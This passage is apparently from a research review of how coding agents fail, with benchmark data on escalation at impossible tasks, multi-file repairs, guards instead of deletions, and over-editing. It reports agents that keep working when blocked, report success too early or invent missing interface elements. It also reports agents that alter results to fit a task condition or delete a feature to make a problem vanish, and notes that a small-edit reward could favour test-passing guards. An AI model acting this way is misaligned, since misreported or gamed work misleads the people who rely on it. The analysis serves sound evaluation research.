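The tool probably failed because its instructions are about infrastructure problems. A missing bug isn't an infrastructure problem, so an agent that followed the instructions closely had no reason to escalate. The experiment doesn't show whether an explicit "bug not found" ending would have worked better. The scoring also required agents both to leave the code alone and to mention the mismatch, and the published results don't separate agents that edited the code from those that only failed to mention the mismatch.

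The follow-up on SWE-bench Verified gives a rare measurement of the harm needless edits can do. Qwen3-Coder 30B worked on tasks in which the bug was already fixed, and the researchers ran the official tests on the code it submitted. Of 203 submissions with known results, 38 failed. The fixed code should pass these tests, so the agent probably broke a working fix in almost one run in five. The monitor was active in half of these runs but issued no reminders, so it can't explain the failures.

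### Action bias or poor use of evidence

Under the persistent barriers, agents could end the run honestly from the start, and they did so in 51.1% of runs. Sol and Terra never reached the limit, so at least those two models could use the basic interface. The others could have stopped but kept working, which fits action bias. The escalation tool changed their behaviour without changing how quickly they found the evidence, much as permission to make no changes helped agents with stale reports.

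The wording of the interface is another possible explanation. Calling the completion tool indicates that the agent considers the task finished, which doesn't fit a task where a locked folder has prevented every edit. The new tool also came with instructions on when stopping was right, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than from overcoming a preference for action. Testing a group with only the basic tools and one added sentence, saying that a blocked task may end unfinished, would help separate these effects.

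The results with the monitor suggest that the model used evidence poorly. When the source files were locked, Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in 4 of 102 runs on its own and in 79 when a message collected the same observations. It had the necessary information in both cases. But the message also raised the question of how to end the run and supplied a nearly complete ticket, so the increase can't be attributed to better understanding alone.

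Liu and colleagues studied general tool-using agents that should have stopped because of something they found while working. In 74% of the failures, the agent continued even though a tool's output had already given it the decisive information. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that could have reported a task as infeasible but instead invented missing interface elements or reported success too early. Neither finding shows that the model understood the information it received.

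An agent that writes down the problem and then ignores it gives stronger evidence of action bias. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) had a model judge look for this pattern in 44 trajectories of a coding agent. In one, the agent noted that its results contradicted a condition of the task, then mechanically altered the results to fit. The judge flagged 16 trajectories, and 15 of them failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant with a second model. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that predicting failure doesn't prove that the judge identifies the pattern correctly. Even if it does, nearly half of the failures didn't show the pattern.

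Agents can fail to recognize that a task is impossible even when they are explicitly allowed to stop. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that agents needed for a task and told the agents to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. The nine models still continued with 23.5 to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. A missing tool is harder to notice than a denied edit because it produces no error message until the agent tries to use it. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%, which suggests that judging feasibility separately helps.

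Agents do not always keep working as long as they can. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long chains of solvable programming tasks, with several hours for each step. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Stopping early and continuing when blocked could both come from a habit of working until the agent's own check passes. An agent with this habit will stop too early when the check is weak and too late when a locked folder prevents the check from ever passing.

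That habit doesn't explain the runs with no bug, where the relevant check passed before the first edit and the agent still failed to stop and report that. Those runs are the better evidence for action bias in ImpasseBench, although the strict scoring makes their exact frequency uncertain. They also show that stopping at an obstacle and recognizing a finished job are different abilities, since Sol never reached the limit when blocked but also never gave the correct response when the bug was absent.

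Failures at persistent barriers probably involve both misreading the evidence and failing to act on it, in proportions that differ between models. Researchers could separate the two problems by pausing a run once there is enough evidence that the task is blocked and asking a copy of the model whether the agent can still make progress alone. If the copy answers no but the original run continues, the model can interpret the evidence but fails to act on it. If the copy answers yes, the model has misread its situation and needs help interpreting the evidence before permission to stop can help much.

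## Repairs that need changes in several places

An agent can fail to fix a bug it is able to repair because it stops after changing one place when the repair needs changes in several. Nashid and colleagues found that 220 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified have more than one hunk. The hunks may sit side by side in one function or lie in unrelated parts of the project. An agent with a locality bias should have more trouble the further apart the hunks are.

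### How success changes as the hunks spread out

Nashid and colleagues collected 404 bugs with multi-hunk fixes, 372 from Java projects and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. Four agents each attempted every bug once: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen Code with Qwen3 Coder Flash.

One of the study's two measures, "spatial proximity", sorts the bugs into five classes by where the hunks of the developers' fix are. The table gives the share of bugs that each agent repaired, counting a bug as repaired if the agent's patch passed every test.

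| Location of the hunks | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 65 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| One file, different methods | 201 | 93.0% | 84.6% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Several files in one package | 72 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Distant files or packages | 51 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 35.3% | 23.5% |
| Scattered across the repository | 15 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
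| All bugs | 404 | 92.8% | 87.4% | 43.1% | 27.0% |

Success declines for only some agents as the changes spread, although Nashid and colleagues conclude that it declines consistently. Gemini CLI's success rate falls from 49.6% on single-file bugs to 30.4% on multi-file bugs, and Qwen Code's falls from 30.5% to 20.3%. Claude Code's rate falls less, from 94.7% to 89.1%, while Codex does slightly better on multi-file bugs (89.1%) than on single-file ones (86.5%). The most scattered class has only 15 bugs, so Codex's low rate there comes from four failures.

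The agents also had help that SWE-bench doesn't give. At least for the Java bugs, the prompt stated that tests were failing, included commands for running them, and set zero failures as the goal. If an agent had repaired only one place out of three, the remaining test failures could often show that the fix was incomplete. Given only a bug report, the same agents might well have submitted more partial fixes.

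The other measure, "hunk divergence", describes how different the changes are from one another. For a patch *P* with *n* hunks, it is

Div(*P*) = ln(*n*) × the average of Div(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*) over all pairs of hunks.

The score for a pair lies between 0 and 1 and rises if the two hunks differ in wording, code structure or file. Suppose the invented shop keeps `None` in its loader and adds the same condition in the three files that capitalize postcodes. If each pair scores 0.3, mostly because the files differ, the divergence is ln(3) × 0.3, or about 0.33. Depending on the agent, the median divergence was 0.31 to 0.40 for the bugs it repaired and 0.45 to 0.47 for those it didn't.

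Because of the factor ln(*n*), a patch can have a high divergence simply by having many hunks. One bug that no agent fixed needs 26 hunks and has a divergence of 1.60, but the average per pair is 0.49. Another needs two hunks and has a total divergence of 0.59, even though its one pair differs much more, at 0.85. Divergence may therefore be linked to failure partly because more edits give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

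A smaller model shows a much steeper decline. *GraphScent* (Naagarajan, 2026) analysed 1,087 attempts at GitHub issues by Gemma 4 31B, an open model that fits on a single consumer graphics card. The model solved 39.1% of the tasks with one-file patches, 18.6% of those with two-file patches and 9.4% of those with patches to three or more files. Bigger repairs tend to be harder in other ways too, so distance probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

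### Finding the place and changing it correctly

An agent can fail because it misses a place that needs changing, or because it finds them all but makes the wrong change. Nashid and colleagues tried to separate these failures by counting a bug as localized if the agent edited every file in the developers' fix, even if it also edited others.

| Agent | Bugs localized (of 404) | Bugs repaired (of 404) |
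|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 267 | 375 |
| Codex | 304 | 353 |
| Gemini CLI | 199 | 174 |
| Qwen Code | 163 | 109 |

Claude Code repaired 108 more bugs than it localized, so at least 108 of its successful patches left out a file that the developers had changed. This contradicts the researchers' claim that localization is necessary for a correct fix.

In one of them, a Java program could crash when it compared a missing value. The developers deleted one helper file, added a safe comparison method to another, and used that method in `DoubleMetaphone.java`, where the problem had appeared. Claude Code edited only `DoubleMetaphone.java`, adding checks for missing values. Both patches passed all the tests. Like patch A in the shop, Claude Code's patch is enough only if no other code has the same fault. A low localization score can therefore reflect either locality bias or a simpler solution.

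The measure is more informative about the weaker agents. Qwen Code edited all the right files for at least 54 bugs that it didn't repair, and Gemini CLI did so for at least 25. In some of these cases, the agent may still have failed to find the code that needed changing, since it can open the right file and change the wrong method.

All four agents failed on the same twelve bugs. Seven of the twelve needed changes in only one file, and for seven, at least one agent had edited every file in the developers' fix. In a bug from the astronomy library Astropy, all four agents edited the right file and the fix consisted of two very similar hunks, so distance can't explain that failure. Eight of the twelve came from JacksonDatabind, a Java library that supplied only about a tenth of the bugs. Nashid and colleagues point to its deep class hierarchies and to behaviour that depends on annotations (labels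 attached to the code). The two Astropy bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, so faulty tests may also have caused some of these failures.

Agents can also break other code while attempting a repair. Of Qwen Code's 396 patches with usable test results, 41 left more tests failing than before, and the worst added 543 failures. Claude Code increased the number of failing tests in 7 of 404 cases.

Not all the failed runs look like action bias. Gemini CLI edited more in its failed runs than in its successful ones (41.7% of actions, compared with 25.6%) and tested less (17.0%, compared with 22.8%). Claude Code edited less in its failed runs (17.3%, compared with 22.1%) and ran more text searches (13.9%, compared with 8.9%). Harder bugs may require more searching, so the extra searches may not have caused Claude Code's failures. Either way, telling every agent to investigate more before editing would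 not address both patterns.

### A suppressed error in Kubernetes

An agent can reach the right function and still make the change on the wrong side of its connection to another function. Kubernetes pull request 134540, one of nine proposed fixes in CNCF's comparison, is an example. The bug is a race condition, so it appears only when operations happen in a certain order. While mounting part of a storage volume, Kubernetes can receive `EEXIST`, the operating system's "already exists" error.

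Kubernetes is written in Go, where a function that fails usually returns an error to the function that called it, and the caller decides what to do. A function can also wrap the error in a longer message. Using `%w` in the message keeps the original error inside it so that the caller can recognize it, whereas `%v` copies only the error's text.

The correct fix preserved the error with `%w` and changed the caller to tolerate that one case. Every agent instead suppressed the error where it arose. In simplified form, with invented details, the two approaches look like this:

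```
Preserve the error and adapt the caller

  In the mounting function:
-   return fmt.Errorf("mount failed: %v", err)
+   return fmt.Errorf("mount failed: %w", err)

  In its caller:
-   if err != nil { return err }
+   if err != nil && !errors.Is(err, os.ErrExist) { return err }

Suppress the error at its source

  In the mounting function:
+   if os.IsExist(err) { return nil }
```

Either patch stops the race from causing a failure, but the choice between them affects any other function that calls the mounting function. Returning the error lets each caller decide whether an existing object is harmless, while suppressing it, as the agents did, reports success even to a caller that needs to know about the object. The engineer who ran the comparison called the agents' solution functionally similar but architecturally wrong, though he didn't report a second caller that it would break.

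"Every agent" here means three runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. One run could only query a searchable index of the code, one could only read the files, and one could do both. The comparison has 27 runs, one for each combination of bug and set-up. The engineer graded the patches himself against pull requests that were still open, and he published no table of scores.

His account of this bug is also hard to follow. He writes that every agent suppressed the error, and also that the two agents with access to the files noticed a partial fix already in the code and stopped early. One of those two used the full five minutes allowed, so the time limit may have ended its run.

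The test is good evidence that a strong model can miss the connection between two functions in a large codebase, but it can't show how often this happens or whether other models do the same. The engineer saw related omissions on other bugs. All three set-ups fixed the central fault in one networking bug but missed necessary changes in `proxier.go` and related code. They all scored well on two bugs whose reports named the exact file, function and expected behaviour.

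### Refactoring across a whole repository

If a precise report helps that much, agents may struggle less with making many changes than with working out which changes to make. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested the two abilities separately on refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Its 100 tasks come from refactorings in 87 open-source projects, where developers changed 92 files per task on average.

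In the instructed version of each task, the agent receives a description of about 1,900 characters that specifies the refactoring. In the open version, it receives only a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". The researchers ran the open version in three modes:

- Direct: the agent starts work immediately.
- Plan: the agent writes a plan, then starts afresh and carries it out.
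- Multi-plan: the agent writes five plans. A judge model that knows the developers' refactoring picks the closest one, and the agent carries it out.

About 81 automatic rules per task check whether old code patterns have disappeared and new ones have appeared. A patch *X̂* receives the alignment score

*A*(*X̂*) = PASS(*X̂*) × IFR(*X̂*).

PASS is 1 if the project's tests show no major regression and 0 otherwise. IFR, the instruction-following rate, is the share of the rules that the patch satisfies. A patch that satisfies 90% of the rules scores 90% if PASS is 1 and zero if PASS is 0. The table gives average alignment scores.

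| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, plan | Open, multi-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Even with full instructions, most models often broke something. Sonnet satisfied 67.0% of the rules, but only 43% of its patches passed the tests. It tended to run search-and-replace commands across many files, while GPT-5.2 made targeted edits and 76% of its patches passed. On the Java testing library Mockito, Sonnet satisfied 99% of the rules but left the project unable to build. Since the instructions specified what to change, these are failures to make the change correctly.

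With planning, GPT-5.2's score nearly doubled, while MiniMax's fell by half. GPT-5.2's average patch also grew from 632 changed lines to 1,672, close to the developers' 1,954. Even GPT-5.2's gain is uncertain, because its two scores have margins of error of 4 to 6 points and Thillen and colleagues published no significance tests between modes. GPT-5.2's improvement from direct to multi-plan mode is clearer, but that mode relies on a judge with access to the answer.

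The multi-plan scores don't support Thillen and colleagues' claim that the agents' suggestions generally include the human choice. Even the best model reached only 20.6% with the judge's help, so most of its sets of five plans probably contained nothing close to the developers' refactoring. The judge also made mistakes, picking the better plan in about 71% of the cases the researchers could check.

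### Inability or a default preference

An agent may make narrow changes because it can't manage broad ones, or because it prefers small changes unless something in the task calls for more. The researchers' case studies contain evidence for both explanations.

The best evidence for a preference comes from a task in the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. The developers had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent in 178 test files. The open task was "Update test mocking dependencies". In direct mode, GPT-5.2 updated two central files and added a compatibility layer that made the old import statements work, leaving all 178 test files unchanged. It satisfied 3.1% of the rules. In plan mode, with the same information about the goal, it made most of the intended changes and satisfied 60.9%. It could evidently do the broad migration, but didn't choose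 it when it started editing immediately. Like the guards that agents add instead of deleting code, the compatibility layer keeps old code working when the task is to remove it.

In a task from gqlgen, a Go library, GPT-5.2 replaced an outdated expression in 231 files without first making a plan, and satisfied every rule. The instruction, "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", stated the scope, and the replacement was mechanical. In plan mode, the model scored only 78.9% because it reached the spending limit of $11 per task before finishing.

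On Mockito, planning alone didn't help. The developers had split one large package into five, while GPT-5.2 and Sonnet mostly fixed misspelled names in both direct and plan mode. GPT-5.2 reorganized the package only in multi-plan mode, where the judge chose the plan. It could propose the reorganization and carry it out, but didn't choose it on its own. Sonnet attempted part of the same reorganization and broke the build, which looks more like inability.

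An agent can get a low open score even if it changes a lot of code. Many of the agents' patches were large but made different changes from the developers'. For one task from Bytebase, a database tool, the entire instruction was "Refactor routing system". The developers had renamed constants in the code that runs in the browser, but Sonnet reorganized the server and scored zero, although the instruction didn't rule out that choice. GPT-5.2's direct patches averaged 632 changed lines, but only 16.7% of those lines matched the rules, compared with 48.5% of the developers' lines.

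For strong models, the gap between instructed and open scores comes mostly from choosing what to change. Part of it reflects a preference for small changes, which a plan or a clear statement of scope can shift. That preference may be sensible, since the average instructed task cost $5.17 with GPT-5.2 and a user who types a five-word request may not want 178 files changed. Weaker models struggle even when told what to change, and Qwen3 Coder scored only 10.7% with complete instructions.

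### Duplicated and inconsistent code

Even when each narrow edit works, the edits can also accumulate and leave a project with several ways of doing the same thing. Much of the evidence for this comes from practitioners, including the two anecdotes below.

The first example is from CNCF's April 2026 comparison. Kubernetes was putting container records in the wrong order after a computer's clock moved backwards. The human fix sorted them by the existing `RestartCount` field, while all three agents added a new field, `Attempt`. Their patches worked, but the next programmer would find two fields for nearly the same idea and have to work out which one to trust. The engineer also noticed that agents tended to write new tests when they should have updated existing ones.

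The other account concerns a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. In 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of agents build one. It had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel. Thillen and colleagues, citing a review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, describe the code as rigid, inefficient and lacking the abstractions a human would use.

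Neither account includes a comparison with people working under similar conditions, and human teams produce duplicate code too. Thillen and colleagues also cite a more systematic test, *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which agents had to keep extending their own programs as the requirements changed. The code became longer and its structure deteriorated.

### Checking for missed code after an edit

Naagarajan's GraphScent addresses narrow edits by searching the repository before the edit and running a check, called Ripple, after it. Both steps use a map of the repository that records which functions call which others and which classes contain them. A program can build the map without a language model, in a fraction of a second for most projects.

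During the search, a model reads the issue and a shortened view of one function or class, and rates that code's relevance from 0 to 3. Naagarajan used 211 Python issues to test whether functions connected to the faulty code rank above unrelated functions with similar wording. With the largest model, functions that call the faulty code ranked higher 62% of the time, where 50% is chance, while functions that the faulty code calls ranked higher 49% of the time. The symptom often appears in the caller, whereas a helper function viewed on its own looks unrelated to the issue.

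GraphScent therefore passes evidence from callers to the functions they call. If a piece of code with relation *r* to a candidate receives rating *s*, the program adjusts the candidate's score by a multiple of

*ℓᵣ*(*s*) = log [ *P*(*s* | *r*) / *P*(*s* | unrelated) ].

For the smallest model, a caller with the top rating contributes 0.26, which multiplies the candidate's weight by about 1.3. A caller rated 0 contributes −1.39, which cuts the weight to a quarter. In the shop, a high rating for the code in `invoice.py` would raise the weight of the loader in `customers.py`. On the 94 issues where keyword search ranked the right code below tenth place, the largest model identified it 23.4% of the time with GraphScent and 12.8% with keyword search. Over all 211 issues, GraphScent's gain over keyword search was only about two percentage points.

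Ripple then works in the opposite direction, from edited code to its callers:

1. The agent drafts a patch.
2. Ripple identifies the functions and classes that the patch modifies.
3. It looks in other files for unedited functions that call the modified ones, and for alternative versions of the same methods in related classes.
4. It lists them for the agent in a message of at most 900 characters.

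In the Kubernetes bug, Ripple could have pointed the agents to the caller they failed to adapt, if that caller was in another file. It would not have helped with patch A in the shop. That patch changes the invoice code, so Ripple would list the code that calls it. The address labels and the export don't call the invoice code, and the loader is called by it. Ripple can find code that depends on an edit, but not other places with the same fault or an earlier cause.

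Naagarajan measured Ripple separately from the search, but only on finished runs. He took failed multi-file tasks in which the agent had missed at least one file in the reference patch, and checked whether Ripple would have listed one of the missed files. It would have in 11 of 22 tasks in each of two runs with the largest model, and in 21 of 71 with the smallest. No agent received Ripple's messages, so the test didn't measure whether Ripple leads to more successful repairs.

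The message might also cause needless edits. Naagarajan asked the models to judge which of the listed neighbours needed changes. They ranked a missed file above an irrelevant one only 58 to 66% of the time, not far above chance. An agent that can't reliably tell the two apart, and that already tends to edit whatever a report mentions, could change correct code in response.

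## Guards instead of deletions, and edits larger than needed

An agent can edit the right function but leave in code that the repair should have removed. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call this tendency deletion avoidance. Other researchers report what looks like the opposite fault, over-editing, in which a model rewrites much more code than the fix requires.

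### A deletion and a guard that pass the same test

Suppose the invented shop used to add a £2 handling fee to orders under £20 and abolished it in January. A customer complains that a collection order still included the fee. The program calculates the total like this:

```
def total(order):
    amount = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    if amount < 20:
        amount += 2
    return amount
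```

One patch deletes the fee. The other adds a guard, a condition that keeps the old code from running in the reported case.

```
Deletion
-   if amount < 20:
-       amount += 2

Guard
+   if order.collection:
+       return amount
    if amount < 20:
        amount += 2
```

A weak test checks only the case in the complaint:

```
def test_collection_order():
    order = Order(items=[Item(price=10)], collection=True)
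    assert total(order) == 10
```

Both patches pass. With the guard, however, a £10 delivery still costs £12. Changing `collection=True` to `collection=False` would expose the mistake.

### Counting deletions by file, function and line

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the developers' patches in SWE-bench Verified with patches from GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE. All five had run in OpenHands. If *G* is the set of lines the developers removed in a task and *M* is the set the model removed, then

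deletion recall = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|.

The researchers ignored lines that the developers only moved within the same function, class or module. In the shop, the guard removes neither of the two fee lines, so its recall is 0.

The researchers checked how close each patch came to the lines the developers had deleted. On 197 tasks that required deletions and that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5.

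| What the model's patch changed | Share of the developers' deletions |
|---|---|
| The same file | 92.5–94.4% |
| The same function, class or module | 68.1–74.4% |
| The exact line, by removing it | 44.6–51.6% |

The shop's guard changes the right file and function but doesn't remove the lines. The exact-line figures are lower than average recall because they pool the lines from all tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with many deletions.

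These averages don't support Ebrahimi and colleagues' claim that models generally delete less than developers. Median recall was 100% for every model, so in at least half of the solved tasks the model removed every line that the developers had removed. A patch also records a rewritten line as a deletion and an addition, so *G* includes lines that the developers changed but didn't remove outright. Between 66.2% and 74.3% of the models' deletions matched the developers', about the same as average recall, as one would expect if the models deleted a similar number of lines but chose some different ones. The 57 tasks that all five models failed provide better evidence of reluctance to delete. Recall on those tasks was only 19.8% to 30.4%, and for every model it was lower than the share of the model's deletions that matched the developers'.

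### Guard-and-Go

To find out what models wrote instead of the missing deletions, the researchers had another model, MiniMax-M2.7, sort 2,358 patches by which of three strategies they used. They rejected any label whose supporting quotes did not appear in the patches.

| Strategy | Share of patches | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace: removes or replaces most of the code the developers removed | 50.8% | 85.2% |
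| Guard-and-Go: keeps that code and adds a condition or bypass around it | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Another approach | 20.2% | 39.6% |

Guard-and-Go also accounted for 494 of the 1,703 passing patches, again 29.0%. In its most common form, the guard handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input, as in the shop example. Other forms catch an exception and return a default value, or correct a wrong result after the faulty calculation.

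The 29.0% is approximate. Only 377 of the 500 tasks involve a deletion by the researchers' own criterion, so five models could supply at most 1,885 relevant patches. At least 473 of the labelled patches therefore come from tasks without a deletion, where there should have been nothing to guard. If none of these received the Guard-and-Go label, the share among relevant patches is at least 36%. If many did, the classifier applied the label too often.

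### When the tests require removal

Ebrahimi and colleagues then added checks to 34 tasks that specific code had been deleted, and ran four newer models on them. Of 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also deleted that code. The gap between the two rates was similar for all four models, ranging from 17.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.5 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

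The added checks search the source file for the removed lines without running the program, so they also fail a patch that keeps a line for a good reason. The researchers chose tasks with many deletions and left out 24 whose existing tests already covered the selected deletion, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks. Still, a third of the passing patches in this group kept code that the developers had removed.

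### Tasks that consist only of deletion

In a full repair, a model may miss a deletion because it is also writing new code. The researchers therefore built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 edits in which developers of real projects only deleted lines. The model receives the whole file and a short request. The researchers chose hard cases, with a median of 34 lines to delete from a file of 1,551.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 79.0% of the tasks correctly, the most of twelve models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.0%, and Qwen3-30B came last with 18.0%. Adding code while keeping the target, which Ebrahimi and colleagues equate with Guard-and-Go, accounts for about a quarter of all failures, calculated from the rounded percentages in their breakdown by model. Deleting only part of the target accounts for about another quarter, and deleting too much for slightly more than a quarter. The breakdown therefore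 doesn't support their claim that adding code while keeping the target is the dominant failure.

Explicitly telling five of the models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points, so the main difficulty was knowing where the deletion should begin and end. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks when given the exact lines, mostly because it deleted neighbouring code or added something.

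Training on deletion examples helped a little. When the researchers added 12,821 of them to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, its success rate on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. The model less often left in code it should have deleted (66.5% of attempts, down from 80.4%), but it more often deleted code it should have kept (16.8%, up from 10.6%).

Agents can also delete the code they should repair. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix problems that a proposed change would introduce into a project. When they worked alone, they often removed the new feature. This is the shortest way to satisfy the instruction, since the problem disappears with the feature. A check that reported such deletions led agents to keep the feature and rewrite the faulty code, though it didn't prevent every removal.

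### Rewriting more than the fix requires

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured over-editing on bugs whose smallest repair they knew in advance. Their paper, *When Models Edit Too Much*, is the formal version of nrehiew's post *Coding Models Are Doing Too Much*. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, which supplies a correct solution and tests for each problem, and put one or two small errors into each solution, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting the end of a list by one. They kept only corrupted programs that failed the tests. The smallest repair is to undo the error, which in half the problems changes a single token (a name, number, operator or similar unit of code).

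Let *C* be the corrupted function, *G* the correct one and *M* the model's version. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess change is

*E*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the correct repair replaces one, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 0.01. A model replaces that token and adds 25 others. The distance for the model's edit is 26/125, or 0.208, so its excess is about 0.20. This is close to the average excess of 0.195 over the 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tested.

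The table gives results for some of the models with reasoning switched on. The preservation prompt is the plain prompt plus an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The researchers calculated excess only for repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Plain prompt: passed | Plain prompt: excess | Preservation prompt: passed | Preservation prompt: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
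| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 passed most of the tests but still made large edits. However, pass rate and edit size are not as separate as Zhu and colleagues suggest. With the plain prompt, the six settings with the most excess editing, all using OpenAI models, passed at most 77.0% of the problems, below the overall average of 81.5%.

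In one problem, the correct repair changed one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks on the input and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Among 530 repairs that changed far more code than needed, 64.2% added checks or fallbacks of this kind, 63.2% rewrote how the function processed its data, and 34.7% changed its outputs or side effects.

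A bug can have more than one good repair, so a large difference doesn't always mean unnecessary edits. An annotator inspected 100 repairs with high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. The set-up may also have encouraged rewriting. Both prompts told the model to "fix and complete" the function, although many of the functions had nothing missing, and the model had to return the whole function instead of editing individual lines. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour with different bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed more than 76% of its tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the prompt asked for minimal debugging.

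### What prompting and training achieved

Across all 50 settings, the preservation prompt reduced average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. Reasoning had no consistent effect, and larger models did not always make smaller edits. Prompting may help less in whole repositories, where *Refine after Generation* (2026) found that asking for minimal patches made little difference.

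Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to make smaller repairs. When they trained it on examples of correct repairs, it fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of error but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. When they used reinforcement learning instead, it fixed 78.2% of the programs with new kinds of error, with an excess of 0.050, and its general coding ability didn't decline.

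In a separate comparison with one error per program, reinforcement learning cut excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged. The training also made edits smaller on real Java bugs, although the small model fixed only about 7% of them with or without it.

### Extra lines in whole-repository patches

Large patches from coding agents often contain useful additions. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Excluding test files, the ratio was only 1.09. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests, 13% documentation and 21% code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

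The researchers removed one block of changed code at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded on average, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' own patches. Most of the agent's unneeded blocks came from steps in which it was writing the fix, and only 4% were left over from exploration or debugging.

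The comparison with developers depends on the tests. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch did. Under that check, the agents did 4.5 points worse than the developers. So it is still unclear whether agents write more unnecessary code than people do, even though their patches are larger.

### Too narrow and too large at once

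Deletion avoidance means leaving in code that a patch should have removed, and over-editing means changing code without need. A patch can have either fault, both or neither. The number of changed lines doesn't show which faults a patch has, as four possible patches for the shop's handling fee illustrate. The line counts for the input checks are invented.

| Patch | Lines changed | Delivery orders still pay the fee? | Unneeded changes? |
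|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the fee | 2 | No | No |
| Add the guard | 2 | Yes | No |
| Delete the fee and add input checks | 20 | No | Yes |
| Add the guard and input checks | 20 | Yes | Yes |

The guard patch is as small as the correct one, but it is an example of locality bias because it handles only the reported case. Adding 18 lines of input checks makes the patch larger but no less narrow. Real guards also vary in size. GLM-4.6's passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developers' patches in 97.8% of cases, while Opus 4.5's were larger in 33.0% and smaller in 45.1%.

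Goel and colleagues' method wouldn't flag the shop's guard either. Removing the guard makes the test for collection orders fail, so the guard counts as needed. The obsolete fee isn't part of the patch, so the method never examines it.

Training a model to make small edits could even encourage guards. In Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, a repair that passes the tests receives the reward

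*r*(*M*) = 0.1 − *E*(*M*),

and a failed repair receives −0.2. This works for their bugs, whose correct repairs are tiny. But suppose the correct repair deletes 40 tokens from a function of 100, and a guard of 8 tokens passes the same weak tests. The deletion has an excess of 0 and earns 0.1. The guard's excess is 8/108 − 40/100, or about −0.33, so it earns about 0.43. A model trained on many such tasks would learn to prefer the guard. A team that wants small patches from training would need to include tasks with large deletions and use tests that require them.

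A habit of adding conditions may partly cause both faults. Guards and input checks let a model handle an awkward case without deciding whether the existing code is right. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models learn a preference for additions from human writing, and that action bias strengthens it. Their training pilot is consistent with this, but it changed only the number of deletion examples and didn't test where the preference comes from.

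### The case for small patches

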